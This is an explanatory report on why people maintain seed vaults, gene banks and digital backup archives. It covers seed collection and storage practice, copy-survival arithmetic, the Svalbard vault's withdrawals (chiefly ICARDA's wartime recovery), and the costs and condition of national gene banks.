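# Why humans maintain seed vaults, gene banks and backup archives they rarely use

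## What is a backup archive, and what does it take to keep one going?

A backup archive is a collection kept so that people can recover something after the original is lost. The best-known kind is the gene bank, which stores seeds, tissue or cells so that their genetic diversity stays available. *Genebank Peer Reviews* cites figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) showing that the world had 871 gene banks for crops and their wild relatives in 2022, holding about 5.9 million accessions. An accession is one catalogued sample, such as the seed from one farmer's barley field, with its own number and a record of where it came from. A frozen zoo keeps living cells, eggs, sperm or embryos from animals in liquid nitrogen. A dark archive is a digital store that opens to readers only after a set event, such as a publisher's failure.

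A backup archive differs in purpose from a working collection, which serves users every day, and from a museum, which keeps objects for people to look at and study. A simple test is whether someone could restore the lost thing from what is stored. A live seed passes this test, unlike a pressed plant. A seed packet can start as a backup and become a museum object once its seeds die. FAO advises gene banks to keep at least 50 seeds of an original sample for reference, partly because even dead seeds help a curator confirm that later generations are the right plant.

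Many gene banks send breeders seed from an "active" collection stored at 5–10 °C and keep a backup "base" collection in a freezer, which staff open only when the active stock runs out or a test is due. Everyday computer backup is only loosely similar. Wheatley (2022) points out in *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation* that an ordinary IT department wants its services running again quickly and plans for recovery over the short term. A digital archive can tolerate downtime, but it has to avoid losing content over a century or more. An archive that has lost every copy of its holdings cannot recreate them the way a business can rebuild its services after a ransomware attack.

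### One wheat sample, step by step

FAO's *Genebank Standards for Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2014) sets out the reference rules for seeds, which are voluntary. A wheat landrace, for example, is a variety that farmers have shaped over many generations. To save one, a collector waits until the seed is nearly ripe, then gathers it from 30 to 60 plants before they shed it.

To have at least a 95% chance of capturing a gene variant that makes up 5% of the gene copies in a field, a seed collector needs a random sample of 59 copies. The probability of missing the variant is then 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If the species mates at random, 30 plants are enough, because each supplies two independent copies. Wheat mostly fertilises itself, so the two copies in a plant are nearly always the same, and the collector needs about 60 plants.

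Heat and damp age seed quickly, so it should reach a drying room within three to five days. Staff hold it there at 5–20 °C and 10–25% relative humidity until its moisture content stops changing. For wheat, this happens at 5–8%, according to Guzzon, Gianella and colleagues (2022), in *Conserving Wheat Genetic Resources*. Staff then seal the seed in glass or foil and freeze it at −18 °C, a temperature chosen partly because it is the lowest that a standard deep freezer with a single-stage compressor can reach.

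Cold slows ageing but doesn't stop it, so gene banks track viability, the share of stored seeds or cells that can still grow. To test seeds, curators germinate a batch, ideally 200 the first time, and count the healthy seedlings. For most crop seed, viability should start above 85%. Guzzon and colleagues give 10 to 15 years as a typical interval between later tests, and cite a finding that wheat in gene bank conditions loses half its viability in 54 years. Each test uses up seeds, and the recommended stock for a self-pollinating crop is only about 1,500. Curators therefore need to space tests far enough apart to conserve the collection but close enough to catch a decline before the seeds die.

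When viability drops below 85% of its starting value, or too few seeds remain for three more sowings, the gene bank has to regenerate the sample by growing plants from it and harvesting fresh seed. For wheat, that takes roughly 140 to 250 seeds. Regeneration is the step most likely to change the sample's genetic makeup. Pollen can blow in from the next plot, local soil and weather favour some plants over others, and a small sowing can lose rare variants. FAO therefore wants gene banks to regenerate as rarely as possible, but waiting can also change the genetic makeup, because the seeds that survive long ageing may not be representative of the original sample.

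The safety duplicate comes last. It is a second copy of an accession, kept at another site in case the first is lost. FAO recommends a distant site, preferably in another country, and if possible at least 300 viable seeds for a uniform accession or 500 for a varied one. Under the usual "black box" arrangement, the host stores the package but may not use or distribute the contents, and returns them only when the depositor asks. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway works on these terms.

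Under a black-box agreement, the depositor monitors its own stock at home, uses the results to infer the condition of the duplicate in the vault, and sends fresh seed when the old seed declines. The vault does not regenerate seed itself. If the depositor's gene bank stops working, the duplicate remains in the vault but continues to age, with no one assigned to renew it. All containers eventually leak, and FAO expects gene banks to replace containers or gaskets within 20 to 40 years and to re-dry some of the seed.

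### Animal cells and digital files

For a frozen zoo, a technician typically grows cells from a small piece of an animal's skin, adds a chemical that limits ice damage, and cools the vials before placing them in liquid nitrogen. At −196 °C biochemical activity halts, so the cells barely age. The cells then need little upkeep, but someone has to keep topping up the tank because liquid nitrogen constantly boils away. Under FAO's rules for frozen plant tissue, which faces the same danger, staff must discard everything in a container if all the nitrogen evaporates. Taking out one vial can also harm its neighbours if they warm too much.

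Testing viability uses up material here too, because staff have to thaw a vial. They can often grow more skin cells from what they thaw, though ordinary cells divide only a limited number of times. They can't grow more sperm or eggs this way.

The disks that store digital files deteriorate with age, as seeds do, though the files themselves do not. *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2024) reports that hard drives in professional use fail at a rate of about 1.25–4% a year and that most have a design life of three to five years. An archive that keeps a file on disk for a century therefore has to move it to new hardware at least twenty times.

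Between moves, damage can go unnoticed. Archivists look for it with checksums, short strings that a program computes from a file's contents. If the string comes out differently later, the file has changed. A checksum can't repair the file, so the archive needs another copy. Guidance from the NDSA, an American alliance of institutions that preserve digital material, describes working out which copy is still correct and using it to replace the bad one.

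A file can survive intact and still be useless if no software can open it or no one knows what it contains. Camera makers have their own "raw" photo formats, often undocumented, and a photographer can lose years of pictures when a company stops supporting one. Archivists respond by converting files to newer formats while they still have software that opens the old ones. Records of what an archive holds matter as much as formats. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research lab and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another lab. Few people knew the tapes existed, and nobody documented their contents. When researchers later wanted some of the data, no one could tell which tapes it was on, and there was too much to index again.

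A cold room or a rack of disks preserves its contents for a limited time, which depends on the material. Well-dried wheat lasts decades, a hard drive lasts a few years, and a vial of cells lasts only as long as its liquid nitrogen. Someone has to check and renew the contents during that time.

### The arithmetic of survival

If no one checks for lost copies and replaces them, adding a second copy raises an archive's chance of surviving a century from about 37% to about 60%. This assumes that each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. A single copy then survives the century with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the chance of losing both copies is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40.

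| Arrangement, with a 1% yearly risk to each copy | Chance that something survives 100 years |
|---|---|
| One copy | 37% |
| Two copies, never replaced | 60% |
| Three copies, never replaced | 75% |
| Ten copies, never replaced | 99% |
| Two copies, losses made good every ten years | 91% |
| Two copies, losses made good every year | 99% |
| Two copies, losses made good every year, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of one event that destroys everything | 90% |
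| Ten copies on the same terms | 90% |

Two copies under yearly repair protect a collection as well as ten that nobody looks at, because repair shortens the time the collection depends on a single copy. With yearly repair, the collection is lost only if the second copy fails in the same year as the first, rather than at any time in the rest of the century.

The last two rows show the limit of adding copies. If a disaster that would destroy every copy has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the chance of survival can't exceed about 90%, even with eight extra copies.

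Baker and colleagues worked out the same logic for two copies of data on disk. Their model separates faults that show at once from hidden ones, which sit undetected until somebody reads the file. Where hidden faults dominate, the average time until the data are gone is roughly

T ≈ α × L² / (D + R)

Here L is the average time before a hidden fault occurs in a copy, D the average time to detect it and R the average time to repair it. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently and falls towards zero as their failures become linked. Based on one commercial drive's published specifications, and assuming that hidden faults are five times as common as visible ones, the estimated chance of losing the data within 50 years is 79% if nobody ever checks. Three checks a year reduce it to 0.8%. With the same checks but an α of 0.1 instead of 1, it rises to 7.8%.

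These figures are poor forecasts because the value of 0.1 is an assumption and, by the paper's estimate, the possible values of α span at least five orders of magnitude. The ranking of remedies is more reliable. In the model for more than two copies, each extra copy multiplies the expected survival time by a factor that contains α, so most of the gain disappears when failures are closely linked.

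Altman and Landau reached a similar result with hundreds of thousands of simulations that also included failing institutions, recessions and wars. Without regular auditing and repair, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over long periods. This is consistent with the 99% for ten neglected copies, which is the chance that a single item survives. A collection of a million items with those odds would lose about 10,000.

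Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the copies look separate. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed one data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped too. In 2024 the Australian fund manager UniSuper lost both of its copies at Google Cloud when a deletion removed its entire subscription. It recovered most of the data from a third copy with another provider. Wheatley notes that three copies in one building are little help in a fire. David Rosenthal, who co-wrote the disk model, argued in *Correlated Failures* (2021) that projections based on the reliability of the storage media are wildly optimistic because they leave out events such as ransomware attacks, which can hit every copy at once.

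Duplicate seed packets share one cause of failure, which is aging. Two packets from the same harvest, dried and frozen in the same way, age at about the same rate, so a depositor can judge the distant one by testing the one at home. A safety duplicate therefore protects well against fire or war but hardly at all against aging. The 1% model is also too optimistic for seeds because it treats loss as a matter of chance, which a packet might escape forever. In fact, every packet eventually dies unless someone sows it.

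### Certain costs, uncertain benefits

A backup archive has to be paid for every year, whether or not anyone needs its contents. Baker and colleagues list costs for power, cooling, bandwidth, administration, floor space and new equipment, and warn that an archive must expect its budget to vary, possibly down to zero for a time. Paper survives such a gap far better than digital files do. *Genebank Peer Reviews* notes that the more a gene bank spends on the security of each accession, the fewer accessions it can afford to keep.

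The benefits are much harder to point to. In a digital archive, the chance that anyone will open a given item during the life of one disk is extremely small. When someone does use an item, the benefit often goes to somebody other than the institution that paid to keep it. The host of a black box, for example, cannot use the seeds it stores. The eventual user may not even have been born when the bills were due, and Baker and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to argue for funding.

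Their most extreme example of delayed benefit begins in the 12th century BC, when Chinese astronomers carved eclipse observations on bones and tortoise shells. Some 3,200 years later, researchers used those records, together with one from 1302 BC, to estimate that the Earth's rotation, treated as a clock, had drifted by just over seven hours. From that they derived the viscosity of the planet's mantle. No astronomer at the Shang court could have foreseen that use. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value", but naming it does not settle how much anyone should pay for it or explain why so many institutions pay at all.

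## What has the Svalbard seed vault been used for?

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) is the only gene bank that has had to recall its seeds in an emergency since the Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in February 2008. It lost access to its collection near Aleppo during the Syrian civil war. Two other gene banks have taken out ten packets between them. The vault's managers publish figures every year showing how often depositors use the backup and what it costs.

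### How the vault works

Svalbard's first seed store was a disused coal mine. From 1984 the Nordic countries' shared gene bank, now called NordGen, kept spare seed there in a steel container, and the permafrost held it at −3 to −4 °C without cooling equipment. Asdal (2025), who coordinated the present vault for NordGen, writes in *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* that this cheap arrangement attracted the attention of gene banks elsewhere. Norway built the vault in 2007. A tunnel runs from an entrance 130 metres above sea level to three rock chambers, which machines cool to −18 °C.

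Gene banks can store seeds in the vault for free if they make their seeds available for research, breeding and education. The gene bank should already have duplicates of the seeds at another gene bank, so the Svalbard copy is a second backup. The depositor ships the dried, sealed seeds in boxes. Staff X-ray the boxes at the local airport and put them on the shelves unopened. Nobody normally works inside the vault, and NordGen opens it for deposits about three times a year.

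Under the vault's black-box terms, the seeds remain the depositor's property and nobody else can withdraw them or open the boxes, according to NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit*. A country can therefore recover only what its own gene banks sent, and a farmer or breeder who wants a variety has to ask the gene bank that holds the original. Press accounts of the "doomsday vault" sometimes miss these limits. The Verge's *Norway will spend $13 million to upgrade its doomsday seed vault*, for example, said governments could request seeds to restart farming after a nuclear war.

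### Eighteen years of deposits and withdrawals

Gene banks had deposited 1,494,785 samples by the end of 2025, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. After 116,547 withdrawals, 1,378,238 remained, from 131 institutions. International research centres own 55% of them, and national gene banks and universities own 40%. Private companies own seven samples.

Holdings reached 1,401,285 in June 2026, as the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) records, and gene banks sent more than 16,000 further samples in October. The vault has room for 4.5 million, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, so it is less than a third full. (The Crop Trust is an international organisation that raises money for gene banks and helps to run the vault.)

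NordGen's notes explain every withdrawal:

| Year | Samples | Depositor and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | NordGen, barley for regeneration |
| 2015 | 38,073 | ICARDA |
| 2017 | 54,354 | ICARDA |
| 2019 | 24,057 | ICARDA |
| 2019 | 7 | Agroscope (Switzerland), rye for regeneration |
| 2020 | 40 | ICARDA, samples listed for deposit that never left its gene bank |
| 2023 | 12 | NordGen, samples listed in the database but missing from the boxes |
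| 2025 | 1 | A Nigerian institute, a badly sealed packet |

Nobody at the vault opens the sealed boxes, so a packing mistake can go unnoticed for years. NordGen noticed that the 12 samples were missing only when it reviewed all its own deposits. To keep the records with the seeds, it now prints each box's contents on a strip of long-lasting film and attaches it to the box.

Depositors have withdrawn nearly 8% of all the samples ever deposited, but almost all of those belonged to one large depositor. Counting gene banks instead of samples therefore gives a better estimate of how often a depositor needs its seeds back in an emergency. Between 2008 and 2025, depositors had seeds in the vault for a combined total of roughly 1,050 to 1,450 years, with one emergency recall, a rate of just under 0.1% per gene bank per year. Because this estimate is based on a single event, the true rate could easily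 be several times higher or lower.

### The ICARDA rescue

ICARDA works on crops for dry regions. In 2012 its gene bank at Tel Hadya, south of Aleppo, held about 141,000 accessions, mostly of barley, wheat, chickpea, lentil, faba bean and fodder plants. Many came from the Fertile Crescent, where farming began. ICARDA started sending duplicates to Svalbard in 2008, and more than 100,000 had arrived before the war broke out in March 2011. Staff got three more shipments out during the fighting, the last in January 2014. By ICARDA's count this brought the total to 116,476, about 80% of the collection.

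ICARDA sent most of its duplicate seeds to Norway as a matter of routine, at a time when, as Asdal notes, people generally thought of Syria as stable. They were already there when Cary Fowler, who had a leading role in setting up the vault, urged ICARDA in a 2011 telephone call to send its seeds "just in case", as he recalls in Popular Science's *Middle Eastern seed bank re-deposits backups into Svalbard's doomsday vault*.

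Armed opposition groups took over the site in 2012, and ICARDA evacuated it in 2015, according to Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025). The seeds in Aleppo had not been destroyed when ICARDA asked for its duplicates in September 2015. ICARDA described them as safely stored, but its staff could no longer regenerate the ageing seeds or send them to breeders, which left the collection of little use.

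ICARDA set up two new gene banks, one at Terbol in Lebanon and one in Rabat, Morocco. Morocco received about 80,000 of the samples, mainly cultivated wheat, barley, chickpea and lentil. The other 36,000 or so went to Lebanon and included faba beans, fodder plants and many wild relatives of crops.

The packets held too few seeds to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to grow nearly everything before it could reopen its collection. Staff sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested it in 2016. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) reports that ICARDA sent fresh seed of more than 20,000 accessions back to the vault in 2017. Seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019).

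Cultivated cereals were easier to grow because staff could sow thousands of accessions at a time. Faba beans and many wild species cross-pollinate, so each accession needs its own cage to keep out pollen from its neighbours, and some cages need bumblebees inside. Mariana Yazbek, who manages the Lebanese gene bank, said in New Lines' *From Syria to Lebanon saving the seeds that could save humanity* that getting it running took five years of hard work, and that agricultural scientists had to become architects and engineers.

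By October 2019, ICARDA had returned 71,229 samples to the vault. At the end of 2025 it had 124,658 there, more than it had withdrawn, although some of these are accessions it had not deposited before the war.

The entire original collection at Tel Hadya was lost, according to Zakaria Kihel, who leads ICARDA's genetic resources team. His account comes from a report by Syria's state news agency, relayed by ITA (2026), Italy's trade agency. Looters had stripped the site, which ICARDA is now restoring. The report puts the permanent losses at fewer than 2,000 samples, or under 1.5% of what the gene bank held in 2012. It does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell which varieties they were or whether other gene banks hold similar ones.

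Syrian farmers lost seeds too, and the vault could not replace varieties that no gene bank had collected. Syria Direct describes families who fled and lost seed they had grown for generations. Others carried seed across front lines, or smuggled it into besieged areas in clothes and bags of spices. Farming collectives in Europe and Lebanon grew some of the varieties and have since sent seed back. These farmers kept the varieties alive by sowing them every season rather than freezing the seed.

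### What would have happened without the vault?

Most of ICARDA's collection would probably have survived without Svalbard, because ICARDA had already placed duplicates in seven or eight other gene banks. According to Al Bawaba's *ICARDA relocates to Bekaa Valley to restore Aleppo seed bank*, ICARDA could either gather those older duplicates in 2015, some of which were 20 or 30 years old, or retrieve a newer set from Svalbard, where it was all in one place.

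Gathering the older duplicates would have been slow because the hosts held them under various legal agreements and ICARDA would have had to collect from each one. The wheat could still have been usable, since its seed lasts for decades in good storage. For shorter-lived species, or seed that a host had stored badly, staff would have needed more tests and larger sowings, and some accessions would have been dead. Nobody knows how many, so the number that ICARDA would have lost without Svalbard is also unknown.

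The vault's clearest benefit was that it saved time. ICARDA was harvesting fresh seed about a year after it asked for its boxes, and breeders could order from the collection again before the war ended.

When the fighting came close, ICARDA had 13,939 accessions, roughly a tenth of its collection, with no duplicate in Svalbard or any other gene bank. Staff sent them to Turkey as an emergency measure. Without that shipment, ICARDA could have lost several times the 2,000 or fewer accessions it reports losing, even with the vault working as planned.

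### Seeds from Sudan's war

Sudan's national gene bank has moved seeds into the vault during the country's civil war. In 2024 its staff rescued part of their collection. The seeds went first to NordGen's laboratory in southern Sweden, where technicians dried and packed them again. NordGen then placed 1,884 samples of 15 species in the vault in February 2025, with support from ICARDA and an emergency fund for gene banks. Sudan sent another 982 samples in June 2026, mainly pearl millet and sorghum, while it was still rebuilding its collection at home.

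Sudan had about 2,800 samples in Svalbard before the 2025 deposit and had withdrawn none of them by the end of that year. The withdrawal figures therefore undercount the gene banks in serious trouble. A gene bank in a war zone may have nowhere safe to sow returned seeds, so leaving the duplicates in Norway can be sensible.

In October 2026, Ukraine also made a wartime deposit of 773 samples of buckwheat and other crops, its first since Russia's full-scale invasion, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

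### What it costs and who pays

NordGen spent SEK 3.78 million (about €350,000) on running the vault in 2025, roughly a quarter of a euro per sample. The largest item was dealing with depositors and handling their seeds, which cost about SEK 760,000. Meetings of the vault's international advisory panel cost SEK 680,000, and publicity and recruiting new depositors together cost about SEK 690,000.

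Norway's agriculture ministry contributed SEK 1.73 million, the Crop Trust SEK 1.57 million and NordGen SEK 0.11 million. NordGen covered the remaining shortfall of SEK 368,000 from a reserve. The reserve now holds SEK 272,000, too little to cover another shortfall of that size.

The quarter of a euro leaves out most of the cost. NordGen's accounts have no line for the building's electricity, cooling or repairs. Statsbygg, the Norwegian state's property agency, is responsible for maintaining the building, and the state has paid for the major works. Construction cost about NOK 45 million ($8.8 million in 2008), according to Wikipedia's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*.

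Meltwater and rain seeped into the entrance tunnel during the vault's first summers, and the operators installed pumps. In October 2016, heavy rain brought in more water than before. The water did not reach the seeds, but the government decided to replace the tunnel because of the leak. In 2018 Norway budgeted NOK 100 million ($12.7 million) for the upgrade, The Verge reported. The work finished in 2019 and included a watertight tunnel and a separate building for new cooling machines. The planned cost was more than twice that of the original vault, without adjusting for inflation, and would pay for about 25 years of NordGen's operations at the 2025 level.

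Depositors pay to grow, dry, test and pack the seed unless a donor does. By the time of the second withdrawal, the Crop Trust had paid more than $75,000 to move ICARDA's seeds to and from Svalbard, according to its *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* (2017). Shipping was a small part of the recovery, which also needed new buildings, field sites and more than a decade of extra funding for regeneration.

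The ministry, the Crop Trust and NordGen share the vault's work and costs under a ten-year agreement that took effect on 1 July 2017 and expires in mid-2027. NordGen's 2025 report does not mention a renewal. Norway owns the vault and has guaranteed its long-term management, so the seeds would still be looked after if the agreement lapsed. However, funding would have to be settled again, since the Crop Trust supplied nearly half of the operating income in 2025.

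### What prompts a deposit

Deposits rise and fall with invitations and grants. NordGen links the peaks of the past ten years to events for which gene banks received special invitations: the vault's tenth anniversary in 2018, a summit with Norway's prime minister in 2020 and the fifteenth anniversary in 2023. Gene banks deposited 92,638 samples in 2018, 32,572 in 2019 and 82,501 in 2020. The 2023 peak was much smaller, about 2,000 samples above 2022.

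Some of this may be due to timing. A gene bank with boxes ready may hold them for an anniversary, which would raise one year's total and lower the next without changing how much seed eventually reaches the vault.

Money has a clearer effect. Storage in the vault is free, but NordGen reports that many gene banks with small budgets depend on outside support to produce, pack and ship their seeds. The number of new depositors rose in 2011–2012, when the Crop Trust ran a project with Gates funding, and 38 more joined between 2023 and 2025, when several donor projects were under way. In Crop Trust's *New countries and a new crop mark first seed vault deposit* (2026), Guatemala's gene bank credits its first deposit, made in February 2026, to an emergency fund that also helped renovate its cold room. In October 2026 the vault's partners won a €50,000 prize and put the money towards helping gene banks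 make deposits, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Partners Direct Princess of Asturias Prize Money* (2026).

The vault is used most regularly for publicity. Asdal says it is probably the Norwegian building best known abroad, and it is among Svalbard's top tourist attractions, though visitors cannot go inside. Some people have asked to get married there. In August 2025 NordGen organised an extra deposit for a visiting Danish minister. The partners use the attention to raise support for ordinary gene banks. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* reports that the Crop Trust's director called on governments at the October 2025 opening to fund these gene banks better.

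### Replacing old seed

The oldest packets have been in the vault for 18 years, and some of the seed had been stored elsewhere before it arrived. NordGen warns that depositors will eventually have to replace old samples, and says donors should fund this as well as new deposits. The advisory panel wants a clear system for notifying depositors when replacements are due.

A few gene banks have begun to send fresh seed of accessions they deposited earlier. NordGen removes an old box once the depositor has replaced everything in it, but by the end of 2025 it had not removed any for this reason. All 325 boxes that had left the vault by then belonged to ICARDA.

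NordGen and five other gene banks are running a 100-year experiment to test directly how seeds age in the vault, rather than infer it from tests at their own facilities. They finished placing seeds of 14 crops there in 2025, including wheat, rice, maize and soybean. Starting in 2030, staff will take out a set every ten years to see how many seeds still germinate.

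## How well are ordinary crop gene banks kept, and how often are they used?

Svalbard holds duplicates of seeds kept in ordinary cold rooms around the world, which also store millions of samples that have no copy in Svalbard. According to FAO's *The Third Report on The State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025), national gene banks hold 84% of the world's roughly 5.9 million accessions, international centres 15% and regional gene banks 1%.

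Gene banks hold less crop diversity than that total suggests. FAO estimates only about 37% of accessions are unique, because different gene banks often hold the same varieties. The count also includes a British research collection of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists use as a laboratory plant. *A small-scale assessment of the availability of EURISCO accessions* (Wijnker and van Hintum, 2025) found 682,541 records from that collection in EURISCO, the shared catalogue of European gene banks, equivalent to more than a tenth of FAO's world total. Wheat, rice and barley make up another 1.7 million. Of the species in gene banks, 44% are represented by a single accession, though many of these are wild plants rather than crops.

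### Who uses the seed

The largest international supplier is CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres that includes ICARDA. CGIAR reports that its centres sent out nearly 6.1 million samples between January 2007 and August 2025, 80% of them to developing countries and countries in economic transition. Most of these samples were new lines from the centres' breeding programmes rather than stored seed. CIMMYT, a centre in Mexico that breeds wheat and maize, sent more than half of the total.

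The gene banks supplied about 30% of what CGIAR sent out between 2018 and 2024. Outside the network, their main recipients are universities and research institutes, followed by national research organisations and gene banks. Companies receive about 9% of the samples, and farmers and charities together receive another 9%. According to Crop Trust's *Annual Report 2025*, international gene banks distributed just over 73,000 samples in 2025. That is roughly one sample for every twelve accessions they hold.

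National gene banks reported sending out 4.2 million samples between 2012 and 2019, more than 90% of them within their own countries. The total is hard to interpret because dragon fruit, pistachio, avocado and mango are among the crops with the most samples, which suggests that part of it was planting material for growers rather than seed for research.

National gene banks also vary widely in how many samples they send out. *Identifying gaps and challenges for conserving crop diversity in genebanks* (Hanson, Jamora and Bramel, 2025) reviewed 20 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, the Near East and Asia. Over five years, Pakistan's gene bank sent out 44,062 samples and Ethiopia's 36,236, together about 70% of the total for the 19 gene banks with figures. The median was about 1,300, or 260 a year. Egypt's sent 331 samples from a collection of about 40,000 accessions, and Yemen's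 sent none. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted research in two of the five years, so the numbers might be somewhat higher in a normal period.

Fourteen of the 20 gene banks work directly with farmers and have served as backups by returning local varieties to communities. These include potatoes in Peru, as well as Andean and Vietnamese varieties used in traditional ceremonies.

### Why busy gene banks have untouched seed

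A gene bank can send out a lot of seed and still have thousands of accessions that nobody has asked for. Suppose one has 10,000 accessions and distributes 10,000 samples a year. If users picked at random, hardly any accession would go ten years without a request. But if nine in ten requests go to the same 1,000 accessions, the other 9,000 share just 1,000 requests a year. Each of those has about a one in three chance of going ten years without a request (e^(−10/9) ≈ 0.33), so about 3,000 accessions would go unrequested over a decade in which the gene bank sent out 100,000 samples.

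Requests to gene banks are concentrated on certain collections. At the Dutch national gene bank, lettuce is the most requested crop, or close to it, every year, which Wageningen University & Research attributes partly to the size of the collection and the amount of data on it. Breeders usually want a particular trait, such as disease resistance, so they have little reason to choose an accession that nobody has described. FAO found that gene banks in 70 countries had described about 30% of their accessions. The lack of requests for the rest may reflect missing information as much as a lack of value.

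*The availability of AEGIS accessions*, a survey by the European programme for cooperation on crop diversity (ECPGR), gives a rough idea of how often gene bank material is used. AEGIS is a shared European collection spread across many national gene banks. In five years, its members sent out about 77,000 samples from 119,112 accessions. Even if no accession was sent out twice, more than a third were not sent out at all. If users had chosen at random, that share would have been about half, and it is probably higher because requests tend to concentrate on certain accessions. Twelve of the 35 gene banks that answered the question had sent out nothing from AEGIS, often because nobody had asked.

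Demand for many accessions can also come at once. In 2023 the gene bank of the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines gave more than 114,000 accessions, close to its whole collection, to the institute's own breeding programmes for a pilot project using AI to measure plant traits. A long period without requests is weak evidence that nobody will ever want an accession, although measuring a plant's traits does not necessarily lead to a use for it.

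### What happens when an outsider asks

Members of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture have agreed to give breeders and researchers in other member countries easy access to many crops. In a study published in 2013, the Norwegian plant scientist Åsmund Bjørnstad and colleagues tested this by asking the members for seed. According to Wijnker and van Hintum, they received material from 44 of 121 countries. Cary Fowler, a former head of the Crop Trust, puts the total at 122 countries and says 54 never replied.

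The treaty's members still disagree about access. They have spent 12 years negotiating changes to their exchange system, and the research institute IISD reports that their eleventh governing meeting again ended without agreement.

Wijnker and van Hintum, who work at the Dutch gene bank, ran a newer test in 2025. They removed thale cress and any plants growing in the wild from the EURISCO catalogue, then drew 100 accessions at random, taking proportionally more from larger collections. They spent five months trying to obtain samples from the 52 institutes that listed them, and classed 38 as available, 3 as possibly available and 59 as unavailable.

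The main obstacle was making contact. Wijnker and van Hintum could not reach 19 institutes, which together listed 40 of the accessions. Some had no working address, and others did not answer repeated messages. Another 11 gene banks confirmed that they could not supply 18 accessions, most often because they had too little seed. War prevented two shipments.

With a sample of 100, the true share of available accessions could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. Wijnker and van Hintum did not telephone anyone, so a persistent breeder might have obtained more. An unanswered email doesn't show that the seed is dead, but seed that nobody will send is of little use to a breeder.

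Gene banks' own reports are far more favourable. Members of AEGIS reported that 96% of its accessions were available, according to ECPGR's *AEGIS Plus publishes desk study on the availability of AEGIS accessions*. Part of the gap comes from what each study covered. AEGIS contains accessions that its members have designated, and 97% of those members responded to the survey, whereas the catalogue also lists institutes that no longer seem to respond to mail. But even among the 60 accessions whose status Wijnker and van Hintum could establish, only 38 were available.

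### The condition of 20 national gene banks

Hanson and colleagues looked at whether the seed was alive and whether people could get it. Each of the 20 gene banks filled in a questionnaire covering 21 measures of performance. Review panels then visited 19 of them to check the answers, and held the discussions for the other one off-site because of security problems. Together the gene banks had more than 459,000 accessions, 89% of them stored as seed.

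Only five gene banks had tested the viability of more than 90% of their accessions. Of the seed accessions that the gene banks had tested, just a quarter met the 85% viability standard. Samples that failed could still be useful, since a curator can grow plenty of plants from a sample in which 70% of the seeds germinate. Seed of some wild species never reaches 85%, even when fresh, but such species can hardly account for a failure rate of three in four. Many of the failed samples were probably overdue for regeneration.

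Only 4% of accessions stored as seed had a safety duplicate elsewhere in the same country, and 10% had one abroad. The gene banks of Cuba, Egypt and Ethiopia hold about 110,000 seed accessions between them, but the three countries reported no duplicates, so a single fire could destroy any of their national collections.

Crops grown from cuttings or tubers were even more exposed, because gene banks mostly keep them as living plants in a field. Sixteen of the gene banks had field collections, with about 41,600 accessions in total. Only one of them kept any plants at a second site, and it did so for only 60 accessions.

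Gene banks had made 47% of all accessions legally available through the treaty's exchange system. After accounting for viability and the number of seeds, Hanson and colleagues found that only 21% were available to send out.

These figures probably make the world's gene banks look worse than they are. The Crop Trust had chosen the 20 gene banks for its projects, partly because their collections were important and at risk, and none is in a rich country. Hanson and colleagues warn against assuming that other gene banks have the same problems. But the Crop Trust also favoured gene banks it had worked with before, so it may have missed some that are in a worse state and have no outside help.

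FAO's worldwide figure for safety duplication is much higher, at 41% of accessions by the end of 2022, up from 15% in 2014. But not all countries count duplicates the same way. Japan and Portugal, for example, count an accession as duplicated if it is in both medium-term and long-term storage, which may be in the same building.

Fowler saw some of the worst conditions in person while overseeing FAO's first world report in the 1990s and later as head of the Crop Trust. At one gene bank, staff had stripped two cold rooms for parts to keep the third running. One country kept its maize collection in a padlocked freezer, and nobody could find the key. Another gene bank had left every sample of fewer than 500 seeds in boxes in the corridor, because the manager believed that international standards required more seeds for long-term storage. When the cooling failed at a gene bank in the tropics,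 staff tried to keep the seeds dry by running a seed dryer at full power inside the storage room, which made the room extremely hot. Fowler was collecting horror stories, not conducting a survey, so his examples are better evidence of how gene banks fail than of how often they do.

### The regeneration backlog

At the end of 2019, gene banks in 85 countries needed to regenerate 24% of their accessions, or nearly 600,000, according to FAO. They had no budget to regenerate 54% of these, or some 320,000 accessions, which was about 13% of everything they held.

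| Region (countries reporting) | Share of accessions needing regeneration | Share needing regeneration with no budget for it |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa (5) | 45% | 22% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (20) | 42% | 27% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (15) | 39% | 24% |
| Northern America (1) | 30% | 20% |
| Oceania (2) | 27% | 25% |
| Europe (22) | 20% | 12% |
| Asia (20) | 17% | 5% |
| All (85) | 24% | 13% |

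Both columns are shares of all accessions in each region. FAO's text gives the unfunded share in Latin America as 4% instead of 24%, apparently a misprint. The figures leave out the United States, whose gene banks hold about 585,000 accessions.

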